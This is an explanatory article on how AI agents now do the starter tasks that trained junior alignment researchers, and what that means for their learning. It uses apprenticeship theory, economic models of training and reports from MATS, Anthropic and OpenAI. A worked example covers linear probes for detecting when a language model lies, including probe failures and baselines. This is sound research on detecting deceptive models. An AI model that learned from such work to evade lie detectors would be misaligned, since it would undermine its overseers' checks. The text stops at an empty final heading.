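# The loss of starter tasks for junior alignment researchers

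## Starter tasks and what junior alignment researchers learned from them

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Most of it now consists of experiments on large language models. Researchers train the models, test them and examine their internal computations for signs of problems such as deception.

Newcomers to alignment research have learned much of their craft from starter tasks. A starter task is a small, well-defined piece of real research work that a senior researcher gives a newcomer and that is useful to the project. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step work such as writing and running experiment code with little human input, now do many of these tasks. Whether that matters depends on what newcomers gained from doing them.

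### How people enter the field

A common path into alignment research is a course, then a fellowship, then a first job. The courses include AI Safety Fundamentals, a reading curriculum with discussion groups, and ARENA, which consists largely of coding exercises. In a fellowship, newcomers are funded, usually for some months, to do alignment research under a mentor. The main example is MATS, based in Berkeley. PIBBSS, Pivotal and LASR Labs run similar programmes, according to *how to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, a guide for people entering that branch of the field.

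The research phase of the MATS fellowship lasted ten weeks in 2024, but *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a MATS report by yams, Jones and colleagues, found that the relevant skills usually take years to develop. MATS therefore relied heavily on selection, looking for applicants already about 90 percent of the way there. Even people with strong technical backgrounds could need six months or more of further training before an alignment team could use them. Much of the learning had to happen on the job, where a newcomer's first assignments were mostly starter tasks.

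The mix varies from team to team, but these six are typical:

| Starter task | What the newcomer does | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a paper | Rebuilds a published experiment and compares the numbers | How much a paper leaves out, and how far a result can drift before something is wrong |
| Running baselines | Applies simpler methods to the problem that the team's new method addresses | Whether an impressive score needed the new method at all |
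| Building a dataset | Collects or generates examples and labels them | What the labels mean in practice, and how often they are wrong |
| Writing an evaluation | Turns a vague worry ("does the model lie?") into a test with a score | The gap between the property people care about and the thing a test measures |
| Debugging training code | Finds out why a run crashed, or why it finished and produced a bad model | How training works, and which failures produce no error message |
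| Plotting results | Turns logs into figures for the team to argue over | How to spot an outlier or a mistake before computing any statistic |

### One task, followed from start to finish

Suppose a senior researcher has read that a linear probe can detect when a language model is lying. She asks a newcomer to reproduce the finding on the newer model her team studies, to see whether it holds.

When a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes such a list as its input. In its usual form, logistic regression, it computes

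P(lie) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training fits w and b to examples that carry the label "honest" or "deceptive"; the language model itself does not change. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method to study the role of a network's individual layers. Probes have since become one of the most widely used tools for looking inside models, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

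Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers above lies.

To get published code running on a new model, a newcomer has to make choices that the original paper may not discuss, such as which token and which layer to take the activations from. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) used the last token of each response, whereas *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) averaged over all of a response's tokens. Kumar trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, and the best layer was 8 of 26 in the smallest and 33 of 34 in the next size up, so it isn't obvious which layer of a new model corresponds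 to the one in the paper. The project gets a working pipeline, and the newcomer learns what happens at each step between a prompt and a score, including which details somebody simply decided.

**Missing the published number.** Kumar's probes all scored 0.998 or better on the kind of data they were trained on, but the newcomer's probe scores far lower. Al Zami and colleagues ran into an extreme case of this when they followed a published recipe for a lie-detecting direction (a list of weights, like w above, that comes from having a model play honest and deceptive characters). They rebuilt the direction for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than those in the original work. Its AUROC was 0.148 on one set of lies that the original work had not covered.

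An experienced researcher would treat 0.148 differently from 0.5. Code that feeds noise into a probe tends to score near 0.5. A score of 0.148 means that the direction separates the two groups fairly well but has them backwards, which suggests a swapped label or a real feature of the data that runs opposite to lying. The miss gives the project team an early warning about a method they may have been planning to use. The newcomer starts to learn which misses are ordinary and which are strange, and to suspect their own code before the paper.

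A newcomer looking for the cause of a poor result has many possibilities to check and limited time, so the order of the search matters. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested 2,000 deception probes and found that the wording of the prompt pair used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the choice of layer for 2.7%, and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt accounted for 71.0%. The probes came from only three layers, so the 2.7% probably understates how much a very bad choice of layer can hurt performance. Still, a newcomer who did not know this could easily lose a week trying one layer after another.

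The other step is to read the examples. Kumar found that in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples in one dataset, the model had answered correctly despite an instruction to lie. The probe scored these about as high as the real lies, which suggests that it was detecting the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention to deceive, rather than the lie itself. Al Zami and colleagues traced their backwards score to wording. In the problem dataset, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge ("I do not know the answer"), while the deceptive characters in the published recipe lied by controlling what they disclosed. Work like this gives the team an explanation it can act on, and it teaches the newcomer which causes to check first next time and probably the habit of opening the data file early.

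**Adding a baseline.** Once the probe works, somebody has to check whether a much simpler method works as well. Al Zami and colleagues ranked the same dataset only by whether each reply denied knowledge, without using the model's activations, and got an AUROC of 0.916. They also compared their directions with 1,000 random ones. On the rows where lies and honest denials were the same sentence, every direction built from role-play on the Llama model scored within the range that random directions reached at the layer they mainly studied. This included a version they had extended with new characters, which had looked like an improvement.

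Passing one baseline does not settle what a probe is detecting. Kumar trained a classifier on the text alone, and it did roughly as well as chance, so the probe was clearly finding something that the words did not reveal. But the problem with the instruction to lie remained. Checks like these protect against an embarrassing claim. They also teach the newcomer to ask what the simplest explanation for any good result would be. A lecture can convey that idea in a minute, but it tends to stick only after the newcomer has lost a favourite result to such an explanation.

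Writing up the results gives the team a record that others can use without repeating the work. The newcomer has to decide which claims to keep, usually with a senior colleague crossing out the ones that don't hold up. Al Zami and colleagues' paper is a fair example of the result. They report that their improved direction fails on one of four models, and that their main detector would have placed 16th of 30 in an outside competition.

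The two papers are evidence of what such a task involves, but neither records anyone's training, and Kumar did the work independently. How much a newcomer learns from the task depends a good deal on who supervises them.

### Why work at the edge of a real project teaches

The standard account of this kind of learning comes from anthropology. In *Situated Learning*, Lave and Wenger (1991) argue that people master a skill by joining the community that practises it and gradually becoming full members. They call this legitimate peripheral participation. It is legitimate because newcomers take part in the actual work, and peripheral because they do only part of it, starting with a small part.

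Their cases show why the edge is a good place to start. Apprentice tailors in West Africa learned the steps of making a garment in reverse, beginning with buttons and hems, then sewing, and finally cutting the cloth. Handling nearly finished garments taught them the overall shape, and sewing the pieces showed them why the cutter had cut them that way. This order also kept beginners from cutting, where a mistake ruins the cloth. Reproducing a paper follows the same order. The newcomer starts from a finished result and works back to the choices behind it, and a botched attempt wastes some computing time.

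Lave and Wenger, drawing on fieldwork by Edwin Hutchins, describe naval quartermasters who work in a team of six to plot a ship's position as it enters harbour. Novices learn the jobs one by one, starting with the instruments that take the readings. The people at the chart have therefore done all the jobs that supply its readings, which makes the team better at catching errors. Similarly, a senior alignment researcher who once built datasets by hand is better able to tell what is wrong when someone else's dataset looks slightly off.

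*Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Newman, 1987) applied the idea to mental work and broke it into steps. The expert performs the task where the learner can watch (modelling). The learner then tries it while the expert helps (coaching), with reminders and partial support (scaffolding) that the expert gradually withdraws (fading). Watching comes early because it gives the learner a mental model of the whole task, which makes later corrections easier to understand. Most mental work is invisible. Unlike a crooked seam in a tailor's shop, a researcher's judgment that a curve looks suspicious can't be seen, so the expert has to say it aloud. In the probe example, the senior researcher does this when she looks at the 0.148 and explains, before the newcomer has touched the code, why she doubts that it is noise.

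The cases in *Situated Learning* are field observations without comparison groups, and Lave and Wenger insist that theirs is a way of understanding learning, not a teaching technique. Collins and colleagues drew their worked cases from school reading, writing and mathematics, though they note that most graduate education already runs on something like apprenticeship. None of them studied AI researchers. They also thought that an active reader or listener can learn things that apprenticeship never teaches. The case for applying their ideas to alignment research rests on the resemblance between the tasks, which seems close but which nobody has measured.

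### Tacit knowledge and research taste

Much of what passes from senior to junior in this way is tacit knowledge, know-how gained by practice that its holder cannot fully put into words. A researcher may see at a glance that a training run has gone wrong but struggle to say which feature of the plot gave it away. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, an essay from Los Alamos National Laboratory, ties this directly to delegated chores, arguing that repeated contact with failed runs and imperfect data teaches people to recognize odd results. The argument is based on laboratory experience rather than measurements, but it fits the probe example well, since someone who has seen twenty ordinary AUROCs will notice that 0.148 is unusual.

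Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions, scope them, and tell which results to trust or follow up. It develops more slowly than coding skill, largely because the feedback is slower. A bug shows up within the hour, but it may take months to see that a project was badly chosen. Starter tasks mostly trained the part of taste with fast feedback, such as choosing the next experiment or recognizing when to distrust a plot. They gave little practice in choosing projects, since the senior researcher had already done that, but they let newcomers watch how the senior researcher chose and see how the choice turned out.

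### Which researchers starter tasks trained

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people in AI safety, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. yams and colleagues used these interviews to distinguish three types of researcher. Iterators are strong experimentalists who run many experiments on an existing agenda and learn quickly from each. Connectors link theory with experiment and create new agendas. Amplifiers know enough to be useful in technical work but contribute most by managing people and projects and by communicating.

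Starter tasks match almost exactly how Iterators develop. In the MATS account, Iterators gain experience by running many experiments while following the field's wider debates, and early on they may work on something simply because others say it is useful. Interviewees repeatedly said that Connectors need to argue with a circle of well-informed people over a long time, as well as study and run experiments, to develop their conceptual skills. Amplifiers mostly develop through ordinary management experience, often outside the field, but some hands-on research gives them the context they need.

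Iterators were also the type that employers wanted most in 2024. Safety teams at the largest AI companies wanted experienced Iterators to clear a backlog of experiments, and small organisations wanted Iterators even if they had only modest experience. The interviews were anonymous, and the report gives a consensus without individual answers, so it is hard to tell how much the interviewees disagreed. They made different predictions about future needs. The findings describe 2024, when clearing a backlog of experiments still required hiring people.

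### Routine work that taught little

Not every chore teaches the person doing it. Lave and Wenger include a case where apprenticeship failed, that of butchers in American supermarkets, from a study published in 1972. A manager typically trained a new apprentice to run the automatic wrapping machine and kept him there until another apprentice arrived, which could take years. In some shops, apprentices at the wrapping station could not see the journeymen cutting meat. One apprentice, told to return some badly arranged trays, said he was scared to enter the back room because everyone there knew so much and he knew nothing. Apprentices in poorer neighbourhoods got more practice at cutting, because errors cost less there.

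Wrapping meat is no humbler than sewing on buttons, but only the tailors' apprentices could see the whole craft as they worked and moved on to the next step. Collins and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in apprenticeship generally, where tasks depend on the demands of the job rather than the needs of the learner. They called this one of apprenticeship's great inefficiencies.

Some starter tasks, such as copying files between servers or reformatting figures for a journal, are useful to a project but teach almost nothing after the first time. Other tasks are instructive only at first. If a newcomer understands a kind of example after labelling fifty, an agent that labels the next few thousand spares them drudgery. But labelling the first fifty is worthwhile, because that is when a person notices that many of the answers labelled "deceptive" are true.

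## Why a senior researcher stops handing out starter tasks

Labelling fifty examples may teach a newcomer a good deal, but a senior researcher, who usually has several other things to finish that week, decides who labels them. Economists have long studied this kind of choice, mostly with law firms, banks and craft workshops in mind. Their models help explain how a senior researcher who wants newcomers to learn can still end up giving them nothing to do.

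### A rule for handing out a task

The rule below is a simplified illustration with made-up numbers, not a finding from a study. Suppose a senior researcher counts only hours of her own time. She gives a task to a junior if

S − C + L > 0

where S is the time she would need to get the task done without the junior, C is the time she would spend instructing the junior and checking the result, and L is the value she puts on what the junior learns, expressed in hours of her time.

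Without AI, the senior researcher would need 10 hours to reproduce the lie-detecting probe herself, and 4 hours to instruct a junior and check the work. Handing it over saves her 6 hours, so she does it even if she gives no thought to the junior's education. With an AI agent, she needs only 1 hour to write the instructions and look over the output. Involving the junior still takes 4 hours, 3 more than using the agent, so she will do it only if the junior's learning is worth more to her than those 3 hours.

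Only S has changed, and the task still teaches as much as before and takes the junior no longer. The junior used to learn from work that the senior wanted to hand off anyway, but now the senior has to want that learning for its own sake. Starter tasks are especially vulnerable to this change because a task small and well defined enough for a newcomer is usually also easy to describe to an agent.

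Giving the junior an agent too may not fix the problem. The junior's own hours do not appear in the rule, so finishing in a day instead of a week helps only if speed matters to the project. The agent may reduce C by answering beginners' questions and catching crashes before the senior sees them. If C falls from 4 hours to 2, the loss shrinks from 3 hours to 1. But the senior would involve the junior for the output alone only if C fell below the 1 hour the agent itself needs. C can also rise, since code that the junior did not write and cannot explain takes longer to check. L falls if the agent does the part of the work that would have taught the junior something.

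Delegating a larger task can still save a senior researcher time. Suppose a project involves so many judgment calls that the senior would need 12 hours to do it even with an agent, but only 5 hours to guide a junior who also has an agent. Handing it over saves the senior 7 hours and gives the junior work, but it is not a starter task, and a junior who has never done starter tasks may not be ready for it.

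If experiments take less time, a team may also run more of them. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, models this for economics research, where the hours of assistant work on a study equal the hours per analysis times the number of analyses. A study with 10 analyses at 4 hours each takes 40 hours of assistant work. If AI cuts the time to 1 hour per analysis, the same study takes 10 hours, but a study with 50 analyses takes 50. Demand for assistants rises only if the number of analyses grows by a larger factor than the hours per analysis fall, which in this example means more than four times.

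Fourie's model also limits how large studies get, because the judgment needed to interpret the analyses grows with the square of their number. A study with five times as many analyses needs 25 times as much judgment, unless more authors join to share it. The argument depends on each analysis still needing some of an assistant's time. Agents could add to the kind of backlog that safety teams had in 2024 by making more ideas worth trying, but juniors benefit only if some of the work is left for them.

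### What one employer gets from training someone

Because S is so low, the decision depends on L, and there is an old argument that employers set L too low. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to pay for training in general skills, which are just as useful to other employers, because a rival can hire the trainee away. Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, applies this to AI in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. His example is Goldman Sachs, which would have little reason to spend millions training analysts if JPMorgan could then recruit them. Running experiments on language models is also a general skill, because it is useful at almost any lab.

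As an invented example, suppose that training a newcomer takes 200 hours of a team's senior time, and that the trained researcher is then worth 500 hours to whichever team employs them. If there is a 30% chance that the researcher stays, the team can expect 150 hours back. Training would lose the team 50 hours on average, so the team doesn't train anyone, even though the field as a whole would gain 300 hours from each newcomer trained.

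Garicano argues that firms got around this by having juniors do useful work while they learned. A law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which paid for the associate's salary and some of the training before the associate could leave. In the invented example, work worth 100 hours during training turns the team's loss of 50 hours into a gain of 50. If agents take over that work, the team is back to losing 50 hours, because the trainee is as likely to leave as before and no longer does the work that made up for that risk.

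There is some evidence that good training makes people easier to hire away. Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, cites a study in which Emanuel and colleagues looked at software engineers at a large American firm. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, but they were also more likely to leave for better jobs.

Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, argues that firms did not hire juniors for their output. A partner checked the first-year associate's document and often had to redo it, and an attending physician often retook the patient history that a resident had taken. In terms of the rule, Harker's claim is that S − C was already negative, and that employers hired juniors anyway so they would learn, with their output offsetting only part of the cost. If Harker is right, employers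 have long valued training for its own sake, and losing the output should hurt less than Garicano fears. But Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, also thinks that firms now invest less in juniors because AI can do their work. Harker and Garicano disagree mainly about how much of the cost the juniors' work used to cover, and neither measures it.

### Paying for training with work

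Garicano had already studied the bargain between novices and experts with Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, in *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017). In their model, the novice has no cash to pay for lessons, and a promise to pay later is worth little because nobody can repossess what the novice has learned. So the novice works for less than the work is worth in exchange for training. The novice can also leave and use whatever they already know, so the expert has to hold back some knowledge to keep them working.

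The most profitable plan for the expert follows the 1/e rule, where e is Euler's number. The expert first teaches the novice, for free, enough to produce 1/e (about 37%) of what a fully trained person produces. The novice then earns the remaining knowledge with labour. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, add that the expert has the novice work harder than is efficient.

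A stripped-down version shows where 1/e comes from. Suppose that a fully trained person produces 1 unit a year, that a novice with partial knowledge produces X, and that both sides discount the future at a rate r per year. The novice earns nothing during training, which lasts T years. A novice who leaves at time t produces X a year from then on, which is worth X/r. A novice who stays until the end will produce 1 unit a year from time T, which at time t is worth e^(−r(T−t))/r. The novice stays only if staying is worth at least as much, so the most that the expert can safely teach by time t is

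X = e^(−r(T−t))

The expert keeps the output, and its total value at the start of training is T × e^(−rT). A longer apprenticeship gives the expert more years of free labour, but a less capable novice in each of them. The total is largest when T = 1/r, and the novice then starts at X = 1/e. With a discount rate of 20% a year, training takes five years. The expert could have taught everything much faster, but then the novice would have had no reason to stay.

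*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds AI to this bargain. AI does the simplest work, so a novice is useful only after learning to do more than AI can. AI may also make experts more productive. The effect on apprenticeships depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, the value that a trained graduate produces with AI's help divided by what AI produces alone. In a revised version, they divide instead by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the ratio is above *e*, apprenticeships are guaranteed to be viable, meaning at least as profitable as they were before AI. If it is below *e*, the expert has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make apprenticeships collapse.

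The simplified version gives the same threshold. A is what AI produces alone, and H is what a trained person produces with it. The expert would like the novice to start at H/e. If A is smaller than that, AI replaces only knowledge the expert would have given away anyway, so the expert loses nothing. If A is larger, the novice has to start at A, and training shrinks to (1/r) × ln(H/A) years. The table uses a discount rate r of 20% and measures the expert's gain in years of a trained person's output before AI.

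| Invented case | A | H | H/A | Years of training | Expert's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 1 | none | 5.0 | 1.84 |
| AI does half as much as a trained person | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.73 |
| AI does most of what a trained person does | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 0.89 |
| Trained people also gain from AI | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 4.60 |

When AI goes from producing nothing to producing half of a trained person's output, the expert loses about 6% of the gain from taking on a novice. At 80%, the expert has lost more than half of it. These gains don't subtract what the expert gives up to teach. If that were equal to one year of output, the expert would still take on a novice when AI is at 50%, but not at 80%. The short apprenticeship at 80% is a good deal for any novice who gets one, but experts would have little reason to offer it.

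The last row shows how AI can restore the bargain. AI still does 80% of what a trained person could once do, but trained people now produce 2.5 times as much as before, so the junior has a lot left to learn and the expert has a lot to gain. Rayo calls this a race between floor and ceiling in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), an article from his business school. In a law firm, junior associates who no longer do menial work start on more advanced work and bill more for it, but they also finish their training sooner, which leaves the partners with less in total. If AI also makes highly trained associates much more productive, the firm may want them more than before. Meeting the e condition guarantees viability, but a large enough rise in H can make up for a ratio somewhat below e.

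### When today's novices become tomorrow's experts

An expert who stops training novices also affects the people those novices would have trained, who had no part in the bargain. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which everyone is first a novice and then an expert. Each expert needs a number of routine tasks done, by novices or by machines. Novices pick up tacit knowledge from the experts they work for, and their skill depends on the best expert they meet. The more tasks they do, the more experts they meet.

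Experts choose between novices and machines much as in the rule above. A machine costs ρ per task, and supervising novices gets harder as their number grows, at a rate c. If novices will work for free, experts give them ρ/c tasks each, at which point supervising one more novice costs as much as a machine. Leaving aside new inventions, knowledge grows from one generation to the next only if ρ/c is above 1. In Ide's example, c is 1 and there are three tasks. When a machine costs 1.2 per task, novices do 1.2 of the tasks and knowledge grows. Knowledge grows more slowly at a machine cost of 1.05 and shrinks at 0.75.

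Once knowledge starts to shrink, each generation of experts knows less, so novices have less reason to accept low pay in return for learning. They ask for higher wages, and experts replace more of them with machines, which shrinks knowledge further. Ide calls this learning breakdown. Two healthier outcomes are possible when machines cost more. Novices do all the routine work if machines cost enough (full learning), and share it with machines at intermediate costs (constrained learning).

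In the same model, an agent used by the junior might lead experts to give novices more work, because c falls if the tool makes novices easier to supervise. Lowering c from 1 to 0.85 in Ide's example raises the novices' share from 1.2 tasks to about 1.4, and increases both current income and later growth. A tool that replaces novices also raises income at first, but future generations are worse off than they would have been without it.

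Novices cannot easily prevent this. In the constrained case they would pay experts to use fewer machines, but they have no savings and their wages cannot fall below zero. Experts also cannot charge for the full value of what they pass on, because novices cannot tell in advance how good an expert is. As a result, the economy automates more entry-level work than would be best for everyone over time.

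Ide also estimates the possible size of this effect, using outside figures for the American economy. He assumes growth of 2% a year, about 65% of which comes from spreading existing knowledge, and 20 years spent in each stage of a career. If AI takes over 5% of entry-level tasks, annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points. At 15% of tasks the loss is 0.17 points, and at 30% it is 0.35. Under other plausible assumptions, the loss ranges from under 0.01 to 0.54 points. He says the exercise is neither a formal calibration nor a forecast.

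Over 20 years, a loss of 0.35 points leaves output about 6.5% lower. That roughly cancels the one-off 7% productivity gain that Ide takes from Aghion and Bunel's forecast for the same scenario. The estimate assumes that novices learn equally from every entry-level task and nothing from each other. The harm would be much smaller if AI mostly took over tasks like copying files.

In a revision dated June 2026, Ide lets novices see which experts are best, so they compete to work for them. Suppose there are as many novices as experts, and each expert who takes on novices needs four. The best quarter of experts then employ everyone. If automation cuts the need to two, the best half employ everyone. Every novice still has a job, but half now work for experts outside the top quarter, so they learn less and pass on less later. The effect reverses if automation saves the best experts so much supervision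 time that they run several projects at once and take on more novices in total. Ide notes that direct evidence that novices move between experts in this way is still scarce.

### How well the models fit alignment research

In most of these models, the novice's work has to cover the cost of training. Grants or programmes pay many alignment fellows, which removes part of the problem because the team does not need their experiments to be worth a salary. Kellogg Insight lists government grants and loans among the ways to keep apprenticeships going, and Garicano suggests that competing firms could share the cost of training through consortiums. Fellowship programmes already do something similar, since they train people whom many organisations may later hire.

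But a stipend for the fellow does not pay for the mentor's hours. The rule at the start of this section did not include salary, so the senior researcher loses the same 3 hours whether her team or a funder pays the fellow. Funders could pay for the mentor's time, but a mentor whose agents make each hour more productive might need a lot of money to give one up. Reducing the hours may be cheaper. If a research manager, one of the people MATS calls Amplifiers, took on 2 of the 4 hours of instructing and checking, the loss would fall to 1 hour, and a modest interest in the fellow's progress would make up for it.

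Becker's argument is probably weaker here than in banking. A bank that trains an analyst gains nothing when a rival hires that analyst, but an alignment researcher who cares about the whole field still gains something when a former fellow does good safety work elsewhere. In the earlier example, if the team counts such work at half its value, its expected return rises from 150 hours to 325, above the 200 hours that training takes. The argument applies more strongly when the fellow leaves for work unrelated to safety. It also holds for a mentor who expects other people to do the training, since everyone in the field benefits from a new researcher but only the person who trains them spends the hours.

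Garicano and Rayo's model fits less well in its details. Their expert spreads the teaching over years to keep the novice working, whereas MATS's research phase lasts ten weeks regardless of how long the mentor wants to keep the fellow. There is no good reason to expect the threshold to be e in such a short arrangement, and alignment research has no billing records from which to estimate the ratio. A doctorate, which lasts years and ties the student to one supervisor, is a closer match. But the race between floor and ceiling does not depend on those details. A mentor has less reason to take on a beginner as agents improve, and more reason if a trained researcher can do far more with agents than agents can do alone.

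Ide's growth figures are for a national economy with 20-year career stages, whereas alignment research is a small, young field where people probably start mentoring much sooner. Fellows also work alongside each other, so they may learn more from their peers than Ide's estimate allows. His point about who learns from whom seems to apply better to alignment research. Applicants can see which mentors have done the best-known work, and those mentors can choose among the applicants. If those mentors start using agents for the work that fellows used to do, a programme may still fill every place by recruiting other mentors. The number of fellows would then hold steady even though fewer of them worked with the people who had the most to teach.

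## What labs and alignment organisations report

In February 2026, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos described how his work had changed, in a remark that Willison (2026), a software developer, posted on his blog. When Papailiopoulos had a new idea, he used to run a rough test himself or ask a student to run a short one, and they went deeper if the result looked promising. Now he gives the question to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gets a first answer using a few days of GPU time and almost no human effort.

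This is the substitution that the economic models predict. The short run was a starter task because Papailiopoulos needed the answer and the student found out within days whether an idea their supervisor liked was promising. His remark is about time and speed, and doesn't mention the student's learning. He does not say that his students now have less to do, and he adds that he doesn't know what the change means for research in the long term. One person's remark is not evidence of how common the switch is. The reports closest to alignment research come from MATS and two AI companies.

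### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most of the interviews were about technical work. MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, so readers cannot tell how many organisations share the expectations it reports.

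The interviewees reported that senior engineers use AI agents far more effectively than junior ones. Senior engineers notice when an agent's code is poorly designed and tell the agent what to change. Juniors often accept poorly designed code, which somebody then has to rewrite. The rewriting adds to C, the hours a senior spends instructing and checking. But the interviewees were mostly team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers. Juniors did not get to describe their own work, and managers are likely to remember code that needed rewriting better than code that caused no trouble.

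The organisations expect to need fewer people for junior technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems. Yet the researchers they most want now are still Iterators, the type that starter tasks trained. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but that the emphasis was shifting. It said that labs still want Iterators, while admitting that AI will largely replace those skills in a few years. It added that labs would now prefer someone between a Connector and an Iterator, or at least an Iterator with exceptional research taste.

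If the relevant skills take years to develop, as MATS found in 2024, someone who began in late 2025 may become a good Iterator at about the time employers expect to stop hiring Iterators. Employers have good reason to be unsure of that forecast, and MATS says only that past predictions were right about the direction.

MATS attributes much of employers' selectivity to a shortage of senior people who can supervise, which would make it hard for juniors to get hired even without agents. MATS trains newcomers and its report asks for donations, which might lead it to stress the need for training but gives it little reason to predict that employers will want fewer juniors.

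Anthropic's hiring seems to be moving the same way. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, told the magazine *Reason* that the company is hiring more people with long experience than it used to, because intuition is now more valuable. Experienced researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now runs them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. The headline goes further than Clark's quoted words, as he is not quoted as saying that the company has stopped hiring juniors.

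### What Anthropic's staff hand over and what they keep

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from that month and from February. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, though they probably differed over whether work they quickly checked still counted.

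People tended to hand over tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, dull, or simple but outside their own expertise. They also handed over work when its quality mattered less, and one person said that throwaway research code went "straight to Claude". They kept high-level planning and design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation.

Apart from the dullness, that list nearly describes a starter task. A senior researcher picks something small and self-contained for a newcomer partly because it is easy to check, and much of the code for a quick experiment is throwaway. Interviewees mentioned one obstacle that may protect some starter tasks. An agent begins without the team's unwritten background knowledge, and explaining it can take longer than doing the work. A newcomer also lacks this knowledge in the first week, but usually has much more of it by the third month.

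Between February and August 2025, the share of Anthropic's Claude Code transcripts that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%, and the share that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. These are shares of usage, so they do not measure how much of this work Anthropic did in total.

Some of the work Claude did was not taken from juniors. Respondents estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened otherwise. On the pre-training team, which helps to train new models, 54.6% of Claude Code use went into new features, much of it running extra experiments. Fourie's model of research assistance allows for this kind of growth, but here Claude did at least part of the extra work.

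Several interviewees worried about losing the ability to check what Claude produces. People who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant to the problem, but they learn how the system works. Claude often goes directly to the fault, so its users can miss that learning. Anthropic calls this the paradox of supervision, because people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. One senior engineer could judge Claude's answers because they had learned to program the hard way, and thought that someone early in their career would need deliberate effort to keep improving. Another employee feared skipping the stage where people learn a task on an easy example before struggling with a harder one. Much of what starter tasks provided was this kind of early practice.

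Other staff were relaxed about losing skills, and one engineer said they could come back if needed. One senior engineer reported that the tools make juniors more productive and bolder about the projects they take on, which is compatible with what MATS heard. A junior who builds something beyond their experience gets broader practice, but is also poorly equipped to spot its flaws. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled Claude proposing a solution that was clever in a dangerous way, much as a talented junior might, and it took experience to recognise the danger.

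The study has several weaknesses, most of which Anthropic lists in an appendix. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal channels and 64 by messaging 207 people directly, so people with strong views about Claude may be overrepresented. It interviewed the first 53 respondents who replied. All the respondents worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and none answered anonymously. The best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

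Productivity estimates deserve particular doubt. Respondents in 2025 put their gain at 50% on average. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, but adds that the true figure was probably lower. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Descriptions of which tasks people hand over to AI are probably more reliable, because they don't require anyone to imagine working without it.

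### Questions that no longer reach a colleague

One person in the 2025 study said 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer found it sad that juniors came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees saw no change in how their teams worked together. By May 2026, another employee had said that work used to run on small favours, such as help getting a script to run, which made people more aware of each other. Asking Claude is faster, and nobody owes a favour afterwards.

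Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that replaced it.

A junior who asks an agent instead of a senior colleague why a run crashed still has to fix the run, so losing these questions matters less than losing starter tasks. But the questions also showed the senior what the junior had not understood. In the probe example, a newcomer who asks an agent only how to fix the code may never hear why 0.148 is a strange number, which an experienced colleague would mention without being asked.

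The help channel also provides the closest measure in these reports of change before and after agents arrived, but it covers requests for help. Neither MATS nor the two companies have published a count of the starter tasks that seniors handed out in, for example, 2023 and 2026. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for the 2025 study, has 24 questions, including ones about years of experience and number of direct reports, but none about mentoring or tasks given to juniors. The published results do not compare junior with senior staff.

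### How much of the work agents can do in late 2026

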